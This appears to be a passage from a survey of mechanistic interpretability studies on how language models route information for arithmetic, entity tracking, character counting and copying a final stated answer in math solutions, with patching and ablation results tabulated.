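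The model therefore doesn't pass b by itself through the positions after b's equation. It reads the numbers at their own positions, and the contents of those positions matter through layer 23 of 28. In pairs with different answers and the same first number, copying the five positions produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, so some combined information may travel through these five positions, mostly through the "=" just before the answer position.

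A probe could decode b at the end of the question with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. But replacing everything at that position had no effect on the answer, so the probe result alone would have been misleading.

Merin also points out that reading the numbers late is as consistent with looking up the answer in a memorized table as with calculating it, because every number has a single digit. The experiment shows where the inputs come from, but not how the model combines them.

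The same model handles a two-step question about facts differently. Given "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", it has to identify the country, which the text never names. Merin took the part of the vector at the city's position that represents the country and replaced only that part with another country's. In 79% of pairs, the model then gave the other country's capital. The country was also easy to read at the last position, but replacing it there changed nothing. So the model forms the bridge state, which represents the country, at the city's position. A head that attended to the city's name from the last position might therefore appear to carry the input, the city, when it carried the country.

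### Working out where to look

Solving a puzzle about objects in boxes can partly involve finding the right place in the text to read. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses short puzzles with a single swap. In one of them, three sentences put a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, in that order. An instruction then swaps the contents of R and S, and the prompt ends with a question about what R holds now, followed by "Answer:". The correct answer is the sock.

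Oh and Demberg found that Gemma-2-9B (2024), a Google model, handles the swap without updating its record of every box. When they patched information about the sock, its effect went directly from the original mention to the final colon. Information about the boxes began to matter only after the swap instruction and passed through several intermediate positions. The model seems to use the swap to identify the original description of Box S as the place to find the answer, and then to retrieve "sock" from there.

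They tested this by copying only the attention weights of one group of heads from another problem, in which the answer was in the first sentence instead of the second. This raised the score of "rabbit", the object in the original problem's first sentence, by 6.79 on the model's logit scale. As a control, they copied the weights from a problem with different objects but the answer in the same place as in the original. The other problem's object gained only 0.26. These heads therefore help determine the position from which the model retrieves a word, rather than which word is at that position.

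Just 38 of the model's 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy, while random sets of the same size reached 34%. Oh and Demberg found broadly similar circuits in Gemma 3 12B (2025), Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B (both 2024), although the heads' roles varied. Nearly all the experiments used a single swap.

This case complicates the donor test described earlier. A head that fetches "sock" does carry the finished answer, but the model still tracked the swap when computing where the head should attend. For such tasks, one also has to test what determines a head's queries.

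A model can also retrieve the right objects with a crude method. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies stories in which objects are put into boxes, removed and moved. In CodeLlama-13B (2023), probes at the last position predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box the question asked about, but probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30%. The box's earlier contents did not show up in earlier layers either. The model apparently gathers the information it needs in parallel once the question names a box.

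CodeLlama handles removals by marking the object as removed, regardless of the box. This works as long as each object exists only once, the instructions make sense and no removed object is put back. Tang and colleagues (2024) predicted when it would fail and tested the predictions on CodeLlama and Llama-3.1-70B. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object.

| Test | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
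|---|---|---|
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and only one pill is removed | 56% | 27% |
| The instruction removes a hat from a box it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
| A peach is removed and then put into another box | 62% | 1% |

The hat test is less clear than the others because its instruction is mistaken. In the first two tests, erasing the mark brought the object back in 59% to 74% of failures, which confirms that the mark was a major cause. This is a heuristic shortcut, flawed because of the mark rather than the direct route to the objects.

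### A rule about the last move

Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-2 XL (2019) a simpler box task. Each instruction moves one named object, and the model has to say where an object ends up. They used activation patching to find the most influential heads. In an example where the last relevant instruction was "Move the watch into Box A", the top five heads attended strongly from the last position to that "A".

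The attention pattern comes from a single prompt, but it suggests a simple rule: find the last move that names the object and copy its destination. The rule doesn't cover objects that never move, whose boxes the model has to take from the opening description. But it gives the correct box for every object that does move, so accuracy on those questions can't show whether the model tracks anything else.

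A small change to the task would break the rule. Suppose that a hat and a key are in Box A and a ball is in Box B, and the first instruction moves the hat from Box A to Box B. The story then ends in one of two ways:

| Last instruction | Where the hat is | Last move that names the hat | Last destination mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move everything in Box B to Box C. | C | B | C |
| Move everything in Box A to Box C. | B | B | C |

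A model that copies the destination from the last move that names the hat will answer B both times, and one that copies the last destination in the text will answer C both times. To get both answers right, a model has to take account of what is in each box. GPT-2 XL might also fail because it can't interpret "everything", so the experimenter should ask about the ball and the key as well, since no instruction moves them by name.

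The same study included a more abstract task, in which models read a sequence of states and actions and predict the next state. The researchers found little evidence of state tracking on this task and concluded that the models were probably matching patterns.

### Merging updates with and without parity

Patching and probes can distinguish two more elaborate methods in the models that Li and colleagues trained to follow three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. Some models merged neighboring updates, while others first worked out the parity (whether the total number of swaps was odd or even) and used merging for the rest. Most were versions of Pythia (2023) or GPT-2 (2019), and many had first been trained on ordinary text.

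In the patching test, the researchers changed the first rearrangement. Then, in one layer at a time, they restored the original activations from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position and checked whether the original answer returned. If a model only merges updates, the effect of the first rearrangement moves towards the end in growing jumps, so the stretch they must restore roughly doubles with each layer.

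Models that used parity also had a region in the middle layers where restoring part of the sequence brought back the rest of the answer but left the parity wrong. The parity must therefore have reached the end of the sequence separately and earlier.

The probes supported this interpretation. In the models that used parity, a linear probe could read it well before the final layers. In the others, a probe could read it only in the last layer or not at all. Probing and patching always put a model in the same group, but only patching shows that the model uses the parity in its answer.

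Only the models that used parity also had early attention heads that attended to the rearrangements that change parity.

Models that only merged updates generally did better on longer sequences, measured by the length at which accuracy first fell below 98%. In the models that used parity, the parity stayed reliable on longer sequences than the full order of the objects did, so the rest of the calculation failed before the parity cue.

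Chance plays a large part in which method a model learns. Models that differed only in the order of their training examples still split between the two methods. Training a model first on parity alone made it more likely to learn the method that uses parity.

### Character counting: no clear routing head

Not every study finds heads with a clear retrieval pattern. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how often a letter occurs in a word, such as "p" in "apple". They tested versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 (all 2024) with two to nine billion parameters. Patching showed that information moves from the word and the letter to later positions, starting in the middle layers. But even the heads with the largest effects had no interpretable attention pattern.

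Datta and colleagues think that the information is spread over many heads. Patching one head at a time could easily miss such a route.

The null result is also limited because the models could hardly do the task. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, while the Llama models gave the three answers almost equally often. Yet probes at the end of the word recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers.

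For the patching experiments, Datta and colleagues kept only examples in which the model favored the right answer. This doesn't ensure that the model was counting, since a model that nearly always answers 1 will favor the right answer whenever the count is 1.

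## When copying the last number replaces the calculation

In some small language models, the answer position copies the last number of a written solution even when the steps before it lead to a different result. This is a heuristic shortcut, although it resembles the route in Liang and Pan's model, where the answer position also gets the last number directly. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied this copying in three models from 2024: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B.

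### A finished solution with the answer changed

Liu took 500 school math problems from GSM8k and mostly used the ones each model could solve. Liu began the model's reply with a finished solution followed by "####", which marks the final answer in this benchmark, so the model only had to add the number.

Suppose the solution says that 3 boxes of 8 pens make 24 pens, that giving away 6 leaves 24 − 6 = 18, and that the answer is 18. Liu could keep the 24 and replace each 18 with, say, 23. A model that works from the 24 should still answer 18, while a model that copies the last number will answer 23. In other versions, Liu changed the earlier numbers or cut the text off before the answer first appeared. The table shows how often the models gave the right answer (the rows use slightly different sets of problems).

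| Solution given to the model | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Earlier numbers wrong, answer right | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Earlier numbers right, answer wrong | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| All numbers wrong | 7.3% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Cut off before the answer appears | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No solution | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

For Qwen and Llama, wrong earlier numbers barely reduced accuracy as long as the solution ended with the right answer. When it ended with a wrong answer, correct earlier numbers hardly helped, and Qwen gave that wrong answer 92.4% of the time and Llama 91.1%. Gemma did so 57.4% of the time, but its results are harder to interpret because the test format suits it poorly and it scored only about 60% even with the original solution.

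Removing the wrong number raised accuracy by 32 percentage points in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 5 in Gemma. So the models can sometimes finish the calculation, but they rarely do when there is a number to copy. In about three-quarters of the problems, though, little calculation remained, because a single operation on two numbers in the last remaining sentence gave the answer. Qwen solved 45.1% of these and 22.5% of the rest. Liu leaves open whether copying suppresses the calculation or only outweighs it.

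In a second experiment, Liu left the right answer in the solution and added a sentence with a wrong one, such as "Therefore, the answer is 45." When the wrong number differed from the right one by 1, Qwen and Llama both copied it about 95% of the time. When it was a random number of the same length, Qwen copied it 88% of the time and Llama 87%. Adding a sentence that repeated the right answer did no harm.

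Gemma copied the added number only 12% to 19% of the time on problems whose format it could handle. It had copied much more often in the first experiment, perhaps because the text in that experiment no longer contained the right answer. Llama also tended not to copy in one case, when the added number was an intermediate result from the solution, like the 24 above. It copied those numbers only 25% of the time, compared with 86% for Qwen.

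### Wording and position

The models don't copy every number that comes last. Liu added the same wrong numbers with different wording and counted how often the models copied them.

| Added text | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence such as "the answer is X" | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "But wait, actually it should be X" | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| Only the number | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note: X" | 20.6% | 33.9% |

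The position of the right answer also affects accuracy. Liu moved the step containing it and shuffled the other steps. With that step at the end, accuracy was 99.2% for Qwen and 96.3% for Llama. It fell to 68.5% and 76.7% with the step three-quarters of the way through, and to 61.4% and 66.7% with the step at the start.

Liu describes the shortcut as positional, but a better description is that the models tend to copy the last number that the text presents as the answer. If they always copied the last number, they would almost always be wrong when the answer came first, yet they were right in more than 60% of those cases.

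How far this counts as a mistake is debatable. In the worked solutions that language models train on, the number after "####" presumably almost always repeats the result just before it, so copying predicts the text well. Liu found the same behavior in versions of the models without instruction training, which fits this explanation. Copying is still a heuristic, because it gives the right answer only if the stated result is right. A model that checked the steps could sometimes correct a wrong one.

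### The heads that read the answer

To find the attention heads involved, Liu ranked them by how much they attended to the correct answer from the last position before the model's reply, then zeroed the outputs of the highest-ranked heads on a separate set of problems. The solutions in these problems were correct, so the test measured whether the model needs these heads to read off a correct answer.

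In Llama, removing the top five heads lowered accuracy from 99% to 79%, while removing five random heads from similar layers had no effect on average. Of the 21 wrong answers, 14 were exactly two or three times the right one. Liu interprets this as a switch from copying to recalculating. It could also mean that the right answer still reached the output by another route and a later part of the network distorted it.

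The Llama result is also less certain than the 20-point drop suggests. When Liu used mean-ablation, which keeps the part of a head's output that is constant across problems, accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points. Much of the original loss may therefore have come from removing that constant part rather than the answer.

The pattern was much more distributed in Qwen. Removing its top five heads changed nothing. Accuracy was still 85.5% after Liu removed 14 of its 336 heads, but fell to 56.5% with 17 removed and 22.0% with 20. Mean-ablating 20 heads lowered accuracy less, by 33.5 points. The random control covered only five heads, so some of the damage could come from removing so many.

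Activation patching gave better evidence in Qwen. Shuffling the steps of a solution had lowered accuracy to 69.3%. Liu then replaced the outputs of 20 heads with their outputs on the unshuffled solution, which raised accuracy to 88.0%. Only six of these heads were also among the top 20 by attention.

In Gemma, zeroing a single head in layer 14 lowered accuracy by 19.4 points, but replacing its output with its average lowered it by only 0.5. The head's useful contribution was apparently the same on every problem, so it can't have been the answer. The head wasn't among the five that attended most to the answer, and zeroing those five together lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points. Mean-ablation of the top 20 heads lowered it by 52 points, so the work also seems to be spread across many heads in Gemma.

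### Larger models and conflicting results

Two larger models usually did not copy the wrong number in Liu's test. Qwen2.5-7B copied it 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on the kind of wrong number. Llama-3.1-8B also made more use of the steps than the small Llama did. Correct earlier numbers improved its accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with less than one point for the small Llama.

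In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) got very different results with a similar test, in which the solutions had correct steps but a wrong answer in the last sentence.

| Model | Accuracy, right last sentence | Accuracy, wrong last sentence | Gave the wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
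| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The two studies disagree most on Qwen2.5-7B, with a copying rate of 100% in Garcia's test and 9.5% in Liu's. Garcia's results partly explain the gap. The 100% comes from a version of the prompt with a more forceful last sentence, and the scoring ignores the sign of the model's answer. With exact matching, the rate is 30%, although accuracy is zero either way. With a milder last sentence, the model gave the wrong number 59% of the time. At around seven billion parameters, copying seems to depend heavily on the wording and the scoring, and neither study gives a rate that would hold for other prompts.

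Garcia also moved the wrong answer to a heading before the question, and the 59% fell to 2%. So position matters for wrong answers as well as right ones.

The 32-billion-parameter model was almost unaffected, and a larger one gave a similar result. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on competition math. They gave the model its own reasoning and made it answer immediately. Accuracy was 91.3%, and it stayed there when they added a false answer three times as often as the true one appeared. Hiding every occurrence of the true answer lowered accuracy to 73.3%. So a stated answer helps this model, but the model usually doesn't need one. The experiment varied how often the false answer appeared, not whether it came last, so it doesn't directly test the small models' shortcut.

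### Reading off an answer and producing the steps

These experiments test what a model does with a finished solution, so they don't show that it skipped the calculation when writing its own. Garcia tested this by stopping Qwen2.5-3B after each step of its own solutions and asking for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after the first step, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% after the complete solution. The 7B version's accuracy rose similarly. The models needed the written steps to reach the answer, even though they may copy the result at the end.

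Copying the last number is sensible when the model has just calculated it correctly, because nothing is left to calculate, but it gives a wrong answer when that number is wrong. Garcia also changed the final answer to a wrong number in solutions that Qwen2.5-3B had written itself, and the model repeated the wrong number 69% of the time. So it copies from its own writing about as readily as from someone else's.

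Liu also let the three small models write freely. Their final answer matched the last number in their solution 96% to 97% of the time, and 90.5% to 95.7% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu takes the matches on wrong answers as further evidence of copying, because errors would otherwise be spread over other numbers. But a model that makes an arithmetic mistake will usually write the wrong result last and then give it as its answer. This would happen whether the model copied that number or repeated the last step with the same mistake, so the experiments with altered solutions are much better evidence.

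### Deciding on a film review from an actor's name

A better test would remove the heads when the copied item conflicts with the rest of the text and check whether the right answer returns. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (*Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, 2025) ran this kind of test on a different task. They trained GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted actors' names into about 0.3% of the training reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

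The model learned to rely on the names. It correctly labeled 84.1% of positive reviews with their original names, but only 54.3% when they contained the "negative" actor. For negative reviews, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 33.4% when they contained the "positive" actor.

Path patching, which isolates the effect of one component on another, identified three heads in the last two layers. The most important one attended from the answer position to the name and directly pushed the model towards the label associated with that actor. Feed-forward blocks, especially the first, prepared this information at the name's position. The causal mask prevents that position from receiving information from later in the review, so the push towards a label can't depend on what the reviewer says after the name.

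Eshuijs and colleagues then removed the heads. A name that conflicted with the review had lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but with the heads removed it lowered accuracy by 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The heads therefore caused most of the shortcut, and the model could classify the reviews about as well without them. However, the researchers planted this shortcut and studied it in one small model, so naturally learned shortcuts may be harder to isolate.

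*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes a similar conflict in pretrained models, such as one that completes "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Negation weakens the models' preference for such wrong words, so some part of the network does process it. Removing certain attention modules largely made the models favor the right word. As with Liu's shortened solutions, the models had some ability to get the right answer, but a stronger association usually overrode it.

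### Heads that follow the reasoning

Some heads attend to a written solution in order instead of going straight to its last number. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. The models write their reasoning first, then a separate answer, which often explains the solution again. In the middle layers, the researchers found heads whose attention moves forward through the reasoning as the model writes its answer. The iteration heads of Cabannes and colleagues also fetch one input after another.

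Zhang and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning by using pairs of simple questions, such as how many sides a pentagon has (5) and how many a hexagon has (6). They replaced the activations at one number in the reasoning with those from the other question. This moved the model's output by up to about half the difference between the two answers.

But the number the researchers changed was in the concluding phrase of the reasoning, where the model had already stated its answer. The result therefore fits simple copying just as well as it fits using the earlier steps. The researchers also patched the whole residual stream, so the experiment doesn't show that the heads they found carried the information.

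Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* that orderly reading is associated with correct answers. Human annotators looked at attention maps for 200 solutions by one of the same models. For 197 of them, the annotators agreed on whether the orderly pattern was present. Among those, it appeared in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 incorrect ones.

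This doesn't show that orderly reading makes the answers correct, since confused reasoning is probably both harder to follow and more often wrong. Steering the models towards the orderly pattern improved accuracy by up to 2.6 points. But the researchers derived the steering direction by comparing correct solutions with incorrect ones, so the improvement might have come from another difference between them.

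### Copying an answer and delivering an operand

In Liu's experiments, the number that reaches the answer position is already an answer, and the model repeats it in place of calculating. In the polynomial task, the number is an operand, and the model needs it to complete the calculation. If $a$ is the last number that a text presents as the answer, the two rules for the output $\hat y$ are

$$\hat y = a \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat y = F(s_n, x_{n+1}).$$

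Only the second depends on the bridge state $s_n$. In the running example, a written solution would list the states 7, 35 and 16, so its last number is the answer, 16, but the polynomial problem ends with the input 9.

| Change | Copying from the written solution | Using the last input as an operand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Last number changes | 16 becomes 17, output is 17 | 9 becomes 10, output is 1 |
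| Bridge state changes from 35 to 42 | output is still 16 | output is 29 |

The last row matches what the two studies found. When Liu changed the earlier numbers in a solution, Qwen and Llama still gave the original answer at least 99% of the time. But in Liang and Pan's state swap, a different bridge state nearly always changed the answer.

An attention map can't show whether the model copies the last number as its answer or uses it in a calculation, and the same head could be involved in both cases. Liang and Pan's model has to copy the input when there is only one. With more inputs, the head could deliver the last number in the same way, and a later feed-forward block could then combine it with the bridge state.

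Liang and Pan's training also makes it harder to copy an answer, because the teacher's written steps stop before the answer, 16. Liu's small models, by contrast, copy the answer when it is already in the steps.
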